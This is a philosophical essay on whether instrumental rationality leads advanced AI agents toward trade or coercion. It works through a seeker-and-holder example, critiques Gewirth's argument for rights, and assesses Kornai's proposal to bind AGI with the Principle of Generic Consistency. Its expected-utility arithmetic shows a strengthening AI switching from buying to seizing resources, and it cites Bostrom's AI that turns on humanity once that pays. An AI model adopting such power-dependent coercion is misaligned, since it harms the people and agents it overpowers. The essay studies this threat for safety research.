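# Whether Instrumental Rationality Favours Cooperation or Coercion in Advanced AI Agents

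## What it means for a rational agent to meet resistance

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Most goals require things that other agents also want or already hold, such as land, money or computing power, and those agents often resist. An agent that meets resistance can strike a deal, stay out of the way, or try to make the others comply. Political philosophers have long asked which of these is rational. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, thought it irrational to go first in an agreement that no power could enforce, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts, whoever performed first would have no assurance that the other would follow. The question now also arises for AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with limited supervision. Developers are already building them, and later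 versions may be far more capable than the people who object to their plans.

In one example, an agent called the seeker has a plan that needs a block of computing time, and another agent, called the holder, controls that time and will not hand it over on request. Either might be a person, a company or an AI system. The case is plausible for AI systems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between such systems, lists the allocation of computing power first among the things they might bargain over. The holder's refusal is resistance, meaning anything another agent does that lowers the chance that one's plan succeeds or increases the resources it requires. Resistance need not be hostile, since the holder may simply have its own use for the machines.

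### Choosing the best means

Decision theory gives instrumental rationality an exact form for cases where the results of an action are uncertain. The agent lists its options and, for each one, the outcomes that might follow. It multiplies the value of each outcome, by its own lights, by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

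where *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *p* is probability and *u* is the value that the agent places on the outcome. An instrumentally rational agent takes the option with the highest sum. Since *u* reflects only what the agent itself cares about, the holder's losses enter the calculation in just two ways: the seeker may care about the holder, or the holder's losses may lead to something else that the seeker cares about.

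In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because many philosophers mean something richer by it. His example, from Derek Parfit, is a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in the richer sense but could still plan flawlessly.

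Philosophers also distinguish what would make an agent's attitudes coherent from what the agent ought to do. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will start it. He is perfectly coherent in intending to press the button. On theories that ground reasons in desires, he even ought to press it, while on theories that ground reasons in what is valuable, he presumably ought not to. Another example in the entry is closer to the seeker's case. Someone has good reason to improve a college's policy, but change requires a unanimous vote and one old don resists every change, so killing him is a necessary means. Some philosophers deny that the reformer has any reason to kill the don, while others hold that there is a reason but that far stronger reasons outweigh it. This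 disagreement matters more when an agent weighs reasons only by its own goals, because such an agent may not have those stronger reasons.

### What the seeker can do

The most obvious response is to trade. The seeker pays the holder, and both end up better off. If both would gain from a deal but disagree over its terms, they bargain. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling described diplomacy as bargaining in which each side partly controls what the other wants and can get more by exchange than by ignoring the other's wishes. The seeker can also avoid the holder by finding computing time elsewhere or changing its plan. It can deceive the holder, for instance by promising a payment it does not intend to make. It can also threaten the holder, or overpower it and take what it wants.

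Discussions of "cooperative" AI easily confuse avoidance with trade. An agent that keeps to non-interference leaves another's person, resources and choices alone, but it owes no help and joins no common project. Cooperation requires the parties to act together, or exchange things, so that each does better than it would alone. A seeker that leaves has fully respected the holder without cooperating with anyone. An argument that reason favours leaving others alone therefore does not show that it favours working with them. Two agents can also cooperate in ways that harm a third, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion between AI systems as a danger alongside conflict.

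In the same work, Hammond and his co-authors define conflict in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' goals neither coincide nor fully clash, as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier. An outcome lies on that frontier when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If an agent walks away from a deal that would have helped both sides, the result is conflict in this sense, although no one has interfered with anyone. A theft that wasted no effort and broke nothing would not be conflict, since the victim could do better only if the thief did worse. Advanced agents could therefore be efficient in this sense without showing restraint.

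### Offers, threats and plain force

An agent coerces another when it gets the other to comply by threatening to make it worse off than some stated baseline. Taking something by force is different. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling pointed out that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but the power to hurt works only on someone who has something to lose, expects the harm, and can escape it by giving way. If the seeker breaks into the holder's system and runs its own programs there, it uses force. If it threatens to wipe the holder's records unless it gets access, it coerces. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls these physical and volitional coercion, respectively. Hammond and colleagues describe AI versions of the second kind, such as threatening to reveal private information extracted by an AI surveillance tool, or hacking a rival system to limit its resources.

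Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject set the terms for most later work. In a simplified form, and with the seeker and holder put in, his account has the seeker coerce the holder when all of the following are true:

- The seeker aims to stop the holder from keeping the computing time.
- It tells the holder that, if the holder keeps it, the seeker will do something that makes keeping it less attractive than giving it up.
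- The holder finds this credible.
- The holder gives up the computing time, partly in order to make the threatened act less likely.

Nozick's conditions leave out plain force, and on his account a threat that the holder defies is only an attempt at coercion. Both choices have critics. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that the vast majority of later accounts follow Nozick in tying coercion to threats. His own account treats threats and force as uses of one power, the power to enforce a decision about what somebody else will do. Prisons are evidence for his view, since they hold people with both walls and penalties for escape. The distinction still matters for the seeker's choice of means, though, because a threat works only if the holder decides to comply, while force can succeed without any decision from the holder.

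Offers are hard to distinguish from threats because both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a test, which Robert Stevens sets out in *Coercive Offers*. It compares how good three things are for the recipient: complying with the proposal (*a*), refusing it (*b*), and the course of events had nobody made the proposal (*n*). Suppose the computing time is worth 10 to the holder. If the seeker offers 30 for it, complying brings the holder 30 and refusing leaves it with 10, so *a* > *b* = *n*, which marks an offer. If the seeker demands the time for nothing and will otherwise destroy equipment worth 25, complying leaves the holder with 0 and refusing leaves it at −15, so *n* > *a* > *b*, which marks a threat. If the seeker pays 15 for compliance and destroys the equipment on refusal, then *a* > *n* > *b*, and the proposal is called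 a "throffer". Complying is better than refusing in all three cases, so the classification depends on where *n* falls. Stevens rejects these criteria because a proposal can be an offer even when the recipient does better by refusing, as a bid of 5 for the same computing time would be.

Nozick's best-known case shows that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline used to judge it. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Others always apply a moral standard, so that on their view only illegitimate proposals are coercive. Kiener objects with the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which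 seems coercive although it is legitimate.

A moral baseline has a further drawback when the question is what reason recommends, because defining coercion as wrongful partly answers that question in advance. The no-interaction baseline, which is how well a party would do if the other did not exist, avoids this. Without the owner there would be no beatings, so his proposal is a threat. In an example from David Zimmerman, an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman asks how the worker would fare without the employer's interference. The worker could leave, so by the no-interaction baseline this proposal is clearly a threat too. A drawback of this baseline is that a rich man who will pay for a dying child's treatment only in return for sex from the mother counts as making an offer, since without him the child would die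 anyway. Joel Feinberg thought such offers coercive. Others prefer to call them exploitation, which can also be condemned.

### The baseline and the disagreement point

Bargaining theory also compares outcomes with the disagreement point, which is how well each party does if bargaining fails. Confusing this with the no-interaction baseline leads to mistakes. Suppose two farms share a river. Alone, the upstream farm would earn 40 and the downstream farm 50, so these are their no-interaction baselines. By sharing equipment, they could earn 120 between them. If the upstream farmer would simply keep farming if the talks failed, the disagreement point is also 40 and 50. Agreement then adds 30, and splitting that equally gives the upstream farm 55 and the downstream farm 65.

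Suppose the upstream farmer now threatens to divert the river unless they reach a deal. Diverting it would reduce his payoff by 5 and his neighbour's by 40. The disagreement point drops to 35 and 10, agreement adds 75 in total, and an equal split of that gain gives the upstream farmer 72.5 and the downstream farmer 47.5. The downstream farmer signs because 47.5 is much better than 10. Although the river is never diverted, she is worse off than if her neighbour had never existed. An agreement can therefore be coerced even when both sides gain relative to the disagreement point.

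*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of another work by Schelling, explains that making threats is tempting because a threat that succeeds need not be carried out, whereas a promise that succeeds must be kept. An agent that threatens may therefore give up less than one that pays. But the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* argues that disagreement points of this kind are suspicious, because the threatening party is prepared to act against its own immediate interest only if it expects the other to give in and split the gains. If the downstream farmer were known never to give in, diverting the river would only mean losing 5.

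### When the best choice changes

Return to the computing time, and suppose that it is worth 100 to the seeker and that the holder will sell for 30. Buying nets 70. The seeker could instead try to seize it. The attempt costs 20, succeeds with probability 0.6, and loses the seeker a further 40 if it fails. Its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 20 − 0.4 × 40 = 24.

The seeker buys, and an observer might well describe it as peaceable. Then its power grows, so that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99 and costs only 2:

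0.99 × 100 − 2 − 0.01 × 40 = 96.6.

The seeker now uses force instead of buying, though its goal hasn't changed and it still places zero value on the holder's interests. Force becomes the better option before victory is nearly certain. When fighting costs 20, force beats purchase once the probability of success passes about 0.93, and when it costs 2, a probability of 0.8 is enough. A weak seeker does better to buy than to fight at any price below 76, while the strong one would pay no more than 3.40.

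Bostrom describes a similar shift at the end of his paper. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as this produces more digits, and stop as soon as it expects to produce more by destroying humanity. He argues that agents with very different goals will value the same means, including resources, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

The arithmetic assumes that the seeker knows its chances, and it covers only one encounter, so nobody retaliates, refuses to trade later or warns others. It also leaves out the holder's own stake of 10. An agent that gave the holder's gains and losses the same weight as its own would still buy despite its new strength, because the purchase is worth 90 to the two of them together and the seizure about 86.7.

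Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a rational agent has reason not to interfere with other agents. Alan Gewirth, a twentieth-century American moral philosopher, argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves if they deny that other agents have a right against interference. Others hold that interference is imprudent, since restraint usually serves an agent's own goals better when it looks beyond a single encounter. Still others hold that the answer depends on power, and that an agent strong enough to take what it wants at little risk has no instrumental reason to hold back.

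These positions do not always conflict directly, because "favours" has several meanings. The claim that rationality favours cooperation may mean that reason requires cooperation, so an agent that coerces makes a mistake even if it wins. It may mean that cooperation usually serves an agent's goals better than coercion, which depends on the likely gains and losses and can change with them. Or it may predict what actual agents are likely to do, and they may not recognise what reason requires or calculate correctly what serves their goals.

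## Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the University of Chicago philosopher Alan Gewirth argued for a right against interference. He thought he could prove a moral statement by logic, starting from the fact that somebody acts for a purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the dominant view in mid-twentieth-century ethics was that nobody could prove a moral statement, because such statements merely express the speaker's attitudes.

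Gewirth would call a strong seeker inconsistent if it took the holder's computing time instead of buying it, because it would be denying the holder something that it must claim for itself. This objection does not depend on the seeker miscalculating its gain, or on how large that gain is. Other philosophers, such as David Gauthier, base their case for restraint on its advantages to the agent, so their conclusions can change when those advantages do.

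The hardest case for Gewirth's argument is an agent that never claims that others owe it anything. Suppose the seeker is such an agent. When a rival attacks it, it says "I will stop you if I can" but does not complain of injustice. It expects the same response from the holder when it tries to take the computing time. Gewirth has to show that this agent contradicts itself.

### How an argument from consistency works

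Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary". A dialectical argument starts from what somebody already claims and works out what else that person has to accept. Usually it binds only people who make the starting claim. For example, a chess club member who accepts the club's rules must accept a loss under them, but an outsider need not. Gewirth looked for starting claims that nobody who acts can avoid making. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, his chief defender, the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, calls a claim dialectically necessary for an agent if the agent cannot reject it without failing to understand what it is to be an agent, and so implying that it is not an agent.

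The method is meant to get around Hume's Law, which says that no statement about what ought to be the case follows from statements about what is the case. Gewirth argues that an agent, from its own point of view, must hold that it has rights, and must then hold that others have them too. He does not infer directly from someone's being an agent that they have rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that, strictly speaking, this proves only what rational agents must believe. Gewirth thought this was enough, because what a rational agent ought to do is whatever it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do.

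David Enoch has questioned whether an argument of this kind can establish what anyone should do. Even if accepting some principle is part of being an agent, an agent may ask why it should care about being one. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, replies that the question is incoherent, because anyone who asks it assumes that attitudes can move them to action while implying that they are not an agent. He may be right, but his reply gives the agent no new motive. A powerful agent seeking computing time could see the contradiction, ignore it and still get the computing time, though it would be irrational by Gewirth's standard.

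### The steps

Beyleveld divides the argument into three stages. Put in the seeker's mouth, it runs as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I count this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue this purpose or any other.
4. So freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, and I must have them.
5. So other agents ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
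6. I have this right for the sufficient reason that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Stage I ends at step 4, Stage II is step 5, and Stage III is steps 6 and 7. From step 7 Gewirth derives the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), which he thinks governs all of morality. Under the PGC, each agent must respect the generic rights of everyone its action affects, as well as its own. The rights are "generic" because they protect what action requires, whatever its aim.

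Bernard Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, disputes step 2, denying that whoever pursues something must think it good. He argues that calling something good implies a point of view from which more than one agent could recognise it as good, and that even "good for me" refers to one's longer-term interests and not only to a present desire. Gewirth's defenders reply that step 2 needs only a weak sense of "good". A burglar thinks it worthwhile to break into a house, and a hedonist who knows that drink is ruining his health still thinks the next glass worth having. Beyleveld's *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) defines valuing a purpose as simply having a positive attitude to it that is strong enough to move one to act. On this reading step 2 is safe, but it adds little to step 1, and the later steps cannot rely on any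 richer idea of goodness.

In step 3, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Violence, coercion, deception and addiction can all take it away. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being covers life, health and mental equilibrium, along with the food and shelter that sustain them. "Nonsubtractive" well-being is whatever an agent needs to keep its existing capacities undiminished, such as not being the victim of theft, slander or broken promises. "Additive" well-being is whatever it needs to expand them, such as education, self-esteem and income.

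Beyleveld calls all of these the generic conditions of agency. He warns against defining them more specifically inside the argument, because what satisfies them differs from one agent to another. Humans need air of a certain composition, but an agent with a different biology might not, and peanuts that feed one person can kill another. The holder's computing time is not a generic condition in itself, since many purposes don't require computers. But stealing it would reduce the holder's means of pursuing its purposes, and so damage its nonsubtractive well-being.

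Step 4 relies on the principle of instrumental reason, under which an agent ought either to take the means its end requires or to give up the end. The principle is normative rather than descriptive because agents often do neither. Under this principle, an agent willing to lose some of its ability to act need not defend that ability, and someone who plans his own death does not contradict himself. Beyleveld therefore concludes in Stage I that an agent ought to defend its generic conditions against interference unless it is willing to accept the resulting damage to its ability to act.

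Most critics accept Stage I. Williams agrees that rational agents want freedom, but adds that they cannot sensibly want unlimited freedom, because choosing and planning make sense only in a world that restricts what one can do. The seeker also accepts Stage I, since in saying "I will stop you if I can" it announces that it will defend what it needs.

### From "I need this" to "you ought not to interfere"

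Stage II introduces a claim right, which puts other agents under a duty. Until now the seeker has made statements only about itself. Gewirth calls the right "prudential", and not yet moral, because the agent bases it on what it needs in order to act and not on anyone else's interests.

To prove the step, Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, supposes that an agent denies it and derives a contradiction:

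- By Stage I, the agent accepts "I must have freedom and well-being".
- Suppose it denies that it has a right to them.
- Then it must deny that others ought to refrain from interfering with them.
- So it must accept that others may interfere.
- So it must accept that it is permissible for it to lack freedom and well-being.
- But this contradicts "I must have freedom and well-being".

Williams, who built an argument modelled on Gewirth's in order to attack it, holds that the seeker never has to accept that "others may interfere". An agent that makes rules for everyone will certainly not make one that lets others interfere with it. But an agent need not make rules at all, and Williams has his agent say, "I make no rule either way." Silence can amount to permission in a legal system, because the law covers so much else, but where there is no law, silence neither permits nor forbids. Others "may"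 interfere only in the sense that no rule forbids it, and whether they can depends on what the agent is able to do about it. The seeker takes the same position as the egoist Max Stirner, whom Williams quotes. Stirner imagines fighting off a tiger and says that the tiger is in the right and so is he, adding, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

Williams also points out that when the seeker considers what the holder should do, it reasons from the holder's goals, and may well conclude that the holder should interfere with it. Similarly, a chess player often sees that her opponent should take her queen, and does all she can to prevent it, without supposing that the opponent owes it to her to leave the queen alone. The parallel is imperfect because chess players have agreed to rules that allow captures, while Stirner and the tiger have no agreement.

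Martin Golding put a similar objection to Gewirth. He argued that an agent can decline to say that others ought not to interfere without asserting that they are free to do so, because its vocabulary may not include words like "ought" and "right". Gewirth answered that he had raised this objection against himself in *Reason and Morality*, and he granted that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without such words.

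His reply is that no agent can. Suppose that a fire threatens the seeker's life and that it can survive only by leaving through a certain door. Unless it is not even minimally rational, it will accept "I ought to leave by that door", and so it already uses one "ought". Gewirth then reasons:

- If I ought to leave by that door, I ought to be free to leave by it.
- So everybody else ought at least not to stop me.
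- My reason for leaving is to preserve my life, so everybody else ought at least not to interfere with my life.
- I need this in order to be an agent at all, so I must regard it as something that others owe me, and what others owe me I have a right to.

This works against an agent that claims to have no use for "ought". But the seeker can accept that it ought to leave without accepting anything more. "I ought to leave by that door" gives the seeker a reason to move, but "Everybody else ought not to stop me" would have to give everybody else a reason, and the seeker's danger does not by itself give its rivals one. If the second claim means only that the seeker will die unless they keep out of its way, it is true, but the seeker never denied it.

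Gewirth anticipates part of Golding's objection. He says that claiming a right against others does not assume that they will accept the claim, and slaves have claimed a right to freedom that their masters did not recognise. The example shows that an agent can claim a right where nobody has agreed to any rules, which Golding had doubted, but not that an agent must claim one.

Other critics thought that Gewirth had equivocated. The 1984 essay collection *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism* includes R. M. Hare's "Do Agents Have to be Moralists?" and Kai Nielsen's "Against Ethical Rationalism". By Beyleveld's account, Nielsen accused Gewirth of confusing "must" with "ought". "I must have freedom" can report a need, as "the plant must have water" does, without putting anyone under a duty. Golding made the same complaint, and Gewirth answered that the agent endorses its having freedom rather than reporting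 on itself from outside, so its "must" is already a kind of demand. The "may" in "others may interfere" has to be judged by the same standard as the "must", namely the agent's own needs as an agent, so the two statements conflict.

That answer secures the contradiction but weakens the right. If "may" means "may, as far as my needs are concerned", the seeker must deny that others may interfere, and in the same sense it must claim a right. But that right amounts only to the fact that its needs rule out interference. If "may" instead concerns what others are at liberty to do, the right would be worth having, but the seeker can insist that it must have its freedom without denying that others have this liberty. Gewirth needs a single sense of "may" in which the seeker cannot avoid making the claim and the claim puts others under a duty, and his proof by contradiction does not provide one.

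### Beyleveld's defence

Beyleveld concedes that Williams's objections are sound against the argument Williams constructed, but denies that this argument is Gewirth's. Another defence, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights and Moral Duties*, also holds that Williams misrepresented Gewirth's argument. Williams had acknowledged that Gewirth's own version differs from his, but thought it failed for the same general reasons.

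Beyleveld (2013) argues in *Williams' False Dilemma* that Williams starts from what an agent necessarily wants, whereas Gewirth starts from what an agent must accept to understand itself as an agent. This difference answers one of Williams's objections. If wanting freedom gives an agent a right to it, Williams asked, why doesn't wanting anything else give it a right to that too? Beyleveld replies that the seeker can drop any particular purpose, including its plan for the computing time, but ought to protect the generic conditions of its agency whatever its purpose.

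Williams's main objection, that an agent can refuse to make rules, is harder to meet. Beyleveld answers it with what he calls the Argument from Attitudinal Consistency. There are only four views, he says, that the seeker can take of interference against its will:

- Others are required to interfere, so the seeker ought to want them to.
- Others have a right to interfere, so the seeker has a duty not to resist.
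- Others ought not to interfere, so the seeker has a right against it.
- Interference is neither permitted nor forbidden.

Stage I requires the seeker to oppose such interference, which rules out the first two views. Williams's agent takes the last view. Beyleveld objects that this view would allow the seeker not to oppose interference, which Stage I forbids. Only the third view is left, so the seeker must claim a right.

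But the last view does not have to supply the seeker's reason to resist, because Stage I has already supplied one. The seeker can believe that it ought to fight off an attacker, because it needs what the attacker would take, and also believe that the attacker breaks no rule. The second belief neither strengthens nor cancels the first. Someone boarding up a house before a hurricane has good reason to resist the wind but does not accuse it of wrongdoing. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can understand a demand, so the seeker could make one, but Beyleveld has to show that the seeker must make one.

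His 2011 article offers a further argument, which he says surely refutes all scepticism about Stage II. If the seeker decided to be completely impartial, and gave the holder's need for freedom and well-being the same importance as its own, it would have to grant the holder a right to them. But it would only be applying to the holder's needs the attitude it already has towards its own. Beyleveld concludes that this attitude must already have amounted to claiming a right.

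The inference does not rule out the possibility that the holder's right comes from the seeker's imagined decision to be impartial rather than from the seeker's concern for itself. Someone who thinks "I ought to eat" and then resolves to treat a stranger's hunger as her own will conclude that she ought to feed the stranger, but her resolution created that duty. Nobody would infer that "I ought to eat" meant, before her resolution, that strangers owed her food.

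In *Reason Without Reasons*, Kramer (1999) responds to Beyleveld's replies as well as Gewirth's book. He allows that a prudent agent may care deeply about others, since prudence covers whatever preferences the agent has, but he denies that prudence entails moral concern. In his view, Gewirth's argument has to hold whatever the agent's purposes are, so it can use only reasons that a wholly selfish agent would share.

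On balance the objection to Stage II stands, and an agent that says only "I will stop you if I can" does not contradict itself. But such an agent can never say that a stronger rival wronged it, or resent what the rival did, because resentment would imply that the rival had owed it something. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard builds her own argument for obligation on resentment. In a passage that Beyleveld quotes, she imagines asking a tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. She says he would resent it, not merely dislike it, and so think that the other person had an obligation to stop. Most people would find it very hard to give up that thought, but an agent that never had it would have nothing to give up.

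### Because I am an agent, or because I am strong

If Gewirth is right about Stage II, the seeker must claim a right to its freedom and well-being. It does not obviously follow that the holder has the same right. The seeker might say that it has the right because it is strong, and that the holder has none because it is weak.

Williams does not help the seeker here, because he says that a consideration that is enough to establish a conclusion in one case is enough in every case. An agent that claims a right simply because it is an agent must therefore grant the right to all agents. The argument depends on the ground of the claim, and Gewirth defends his choice of agency with what he calls the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency. If the seeker has its right only because it is strong, it must admit that it would have no right if it became weak. But a weakened seeker would still be an agent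 with purposes, and by Stage II every agent must claim the right. The seeker would then have to claim a right that it had admitted it would lack. The same reasoning excludes merit, race, profession or any other feature that an agent could lose while remaining an agent.

Arval Morris objected that agents differ in their capacity for action, so Gewirth's own theory gives more rights to the more capable. Gewirth replied that agents have rights because they are prospective agents with purposes they want to fulfil, not because of their abilities, and that being such an agent does not come in degrees. A stronger agent can enforce its claims more easily, but that does not give it greater rights.

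The dissertation *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* disputes that being a prospective agent is the only sufficient ground for the claim. Gewirth's reply is good, but only against an agent that must claim the right in all circumstances. An agent that merely happens to claim a right can base it on strength and accept that it would lose the right by becoming weak. It would have no complaint against anyone stronger, but it would be consistent. "Might is right" is therefore a coherent position again if Stage II fails.

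The seeker could also try to base its claim on being this particular agent. "I am an agent" would then mean "I am the one who values my purposes", which is true of nobody else. Beyleveld, who finds a version of this objection in the work of J. Scheuermann, answers that the seeker cannot think of itself as this agent without thinking of itself as an agent, a member of a class to which others could belong. If "agent" meant only "the one who values the seeker's purposes", the seeker could not imagine another agent, and so could not claim a right, because one claims rights against other agents.

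This shows that the seeker must recognise the holder as an agent like itself, but not that it must treat the holder's reasons as binding on it. Korsgaard observes that consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are reasons for me, but it does not require me to share your reasons. Suppose that each agent ought to defend its own freedom. This rule applies to every agent, yet it gives the seeker and the holder good reason to fight each other.

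To close the gap, Beyleveld argues that the seeker and the holder have the same reason for defending themselves, namely that each is an agent, and not just similar reasons. He infers that the seeker must accept the holder's will as the supreme authority over what happens to the holder. If the seeker attacks, it puts its own will in that place and contradicts itself. Beyleveld considers the objection that an attack might be no different from an earthquake that left the holder helpless. The earthquake would not contradict anybody's principles. It would only make it impossible for the holder to defend itself, and nobody is required to do the impossible. He replies that an attack, unlike an earthquake, is willed, so the seeker would be making the holder's authority over itself depend on the seeker's own choices.

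But the seeker never has to grant that authority. It can agree that being an agent gives the holder reason to resist, just as it gives the seeker reason to defend itself, without agreeing that the holder's will settles what the seeker may do. The inference works only if each agent's reason already binds every other agent, which Stage II was supposed to establish. A later defence, *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, argues that prudence itself requires agents to identify with the role of a generic agent. Williams would resist this too, because nobody is merely a rational agent. What a particular person should do as a rational agent, "however powerful or effective he may be", is therefore not what he should do if he were a rational agent and nothing more. A test that requires people to ignore their own powers and position suits those who already care about justice, so it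 does not suit the seeker, who doesn't care about justice.

### What the principle would require

If the whole argument succeeded, it would rule out most of what the seeker might do to the holder without its consent. Threats and deception would violate the holder's right to freedom, and seizing the computing time would violate its rights to both freedom and well-being. The seeker could still buy computing time from the holder or look elsewhere. The rights Gewirth defends follow what lawyers call the will conception, under which whoever has a right can release others from the duties it creates, so a sale the holder freely agrees to violates no right.

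The PGC also requires an agent to help others secure freedom and well-being when they cannot do so by their own efforts and it can help without comparable loss to itself. If the holder were starving and the seeker had food to spare, leaving the holder alone would not be enough. According to the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Gewirth, Alan* (1992), earlier versions of Gewirth's argument produced only rights against coercion and harm. Some of his defenders still reject the rights to help. Beyleveld argues that these rights are parallel to the rights against interference and do not depend on them. An agent without food cannot act, whether somebody took the food or there was none to begin with. He adds that many of the duties to help fall on states and other institutions before they fall on individuals.

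The duty to help can also count against the holder. When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whichever condition agents need more to act. If the seeker needed an hour of computing time to stay alive and the holder wanted it for a game, the seeker's claim would take priority under the PGC, and the holder would be wrong to refuse. The PGC therefore does not protect every act of resistance. It also does not require joint projects or profitable trade. An agent that kept entirely to itself would satisfy the PGC unless the duty to help applied.

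### If the rights step fails

Even without the disputed Stage II, the argument gives a conditional result. Beyleveld's 2011 article shows that anyone who accepts Stage I and also believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept the PGC. Such a person already thinks that other agents' basic needs matter as much as her own, and Stage I identifies those needs. Beyleveld applies this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose first article says that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. He argues that any government or court that sincerely accepts this must interpret human rights in line with the PGC. The conclusion is substantial, but it depends on a commitment to equality that an agent can lack without contradicting itself.

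Stage I does not settle whether an agent without that commitment should show restraint or attack. The seeker ought to protect its own freedom and well-being, and in some circumstances it may protect them best by disabling a rival first. Stage I also applies to the holder. Whatever its goals, the holder needs freedom and well-being to pursue them, so it has reason to defend both. If the seeker threatens either, it should expect the holder to resist and must account for that resistance in its plans.

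## Whether Gewirth's argument would bind an artificial agent

Some researchers have proposed using Gewirth's argument to make AI safe. The idea comes from *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai 2014), which deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can reason and act at least as well as people. An AGI acts for purposes and reasons about what it does, so it fits Gewirth's definition of an agent. Kornai concludes that if Gewirth's argument is sound, an AGI must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), whatever goals its designers gave it.

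Kornai turned to logic for a guarantee that no physical safeguard could give. He took natural mass extinctions, which happen about once in 10⁸ years, as a background risk that an AI should not exceed. A processor at the limits of physics could perform about 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year, so to stay within that risk it could make at most one catastrophic error in 10⁶⁴ operations. Even the best measurements in physics are accurate only to about one part in 10¹². Long mathematical proofs are not reliable enough either, because errors in them can go unnoticed for years. Kornai therefore wanted a proof short enough for many people, and a computer, to check. He wanted it to be like the proof of Sylow's first theorem, a basic result in algebra that two people verified by computer in two weeks.

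Kornai compared the PGC with the impossibility of squaring the circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. Any AI that tried would fail, however clever it was, and we can predict this without knowing its utility function, the values *u* in the formula for expected utility. He hoped to bind AI to the PGC in the same way. The PGC would not make an AI promote human welfare or preserve human values, but he thought it would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

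### Squaring the circle and breaking a rule

The comparison fails because an AI that seizes the holder's computing time does get it, whereas an AI that tries to square the circle cannot succeed. A proof of the PGC would show that any agent that violates it contradicts itself, but not that agents are unable to violate it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes the same point about moral rules in general, noting that an agent can recognise an obligation and still break it, while nobody can break a physical law.

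Kornai adds that others can exploit an agent that denies Sylow's theorem. Plans that rely on a false belief about algebra go wrong, but it is much less clear which of the seeker's plans would go wrong if it falsely denied that the holder had rights.

He also calls the agent's utility function "entirely irrelevant". It is irrelevant to whether the argument is valid, but it affects what the agent does with the conclusion. In the earlier example, the strong seeker expected 96.6 from seizing the computing time and 70 from buying it. Contradicting itself would change its choice only if the contradiction reduced the value of seizing by more than 26.6, either because the agent disliked being inconsistent or because inconsistency damaged its other plans. The proof does not show that contradiction would cause such a loss.

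Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, call a version of this difficulty "Hume's problem", after David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. They picture an AI that combines a theorem prover, which makes deductions, with a learned system that maximises utility. Ethical behaviour may require the theorem prover to override the learned system. Human reasoning can sometimes override other drives, as when people volunteer for dangerous missions on principle, but nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because the hindbrain takes over. Kornai et al. do not claim to know which design would work. They propose experiments in a closed environment where the AI can only prove theorems, with tasks that progress from simple formulas to moral problems, and they say that much of this is still a research plan.

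They argue for using the PGC instead of human values on the grounds that an AI's values may drift as it develops, while its rationality can only increase. If ethics followed from rationality, a more capable AI would also be a safer one. But if experiments favoured a design in which the theorem prover overrides the utility, the prover would have priority because engineers built the AI that way, and they could give the same priority to an unproved rule. The proof would add something only if it made the AI less likely to remove the rule later, which again depends on how much the AI cares about consistency.

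### What the computer checked

Kornai's plan required a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller produced one in 2018 with Isabelle/HOL, a program that tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The current version is their *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026).

Ordinary logic has no symbol for "ought", so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined two specialised logics. One, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, handles conditional obligations of the form "A ought to be so, given B". It remains consistent when someone violates one duty and thereby incurs another, such as paying compensation. The other is David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here". "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller similarly treat Gewirth's "dialectically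 necessary" claims as true from every agent's standpoint.

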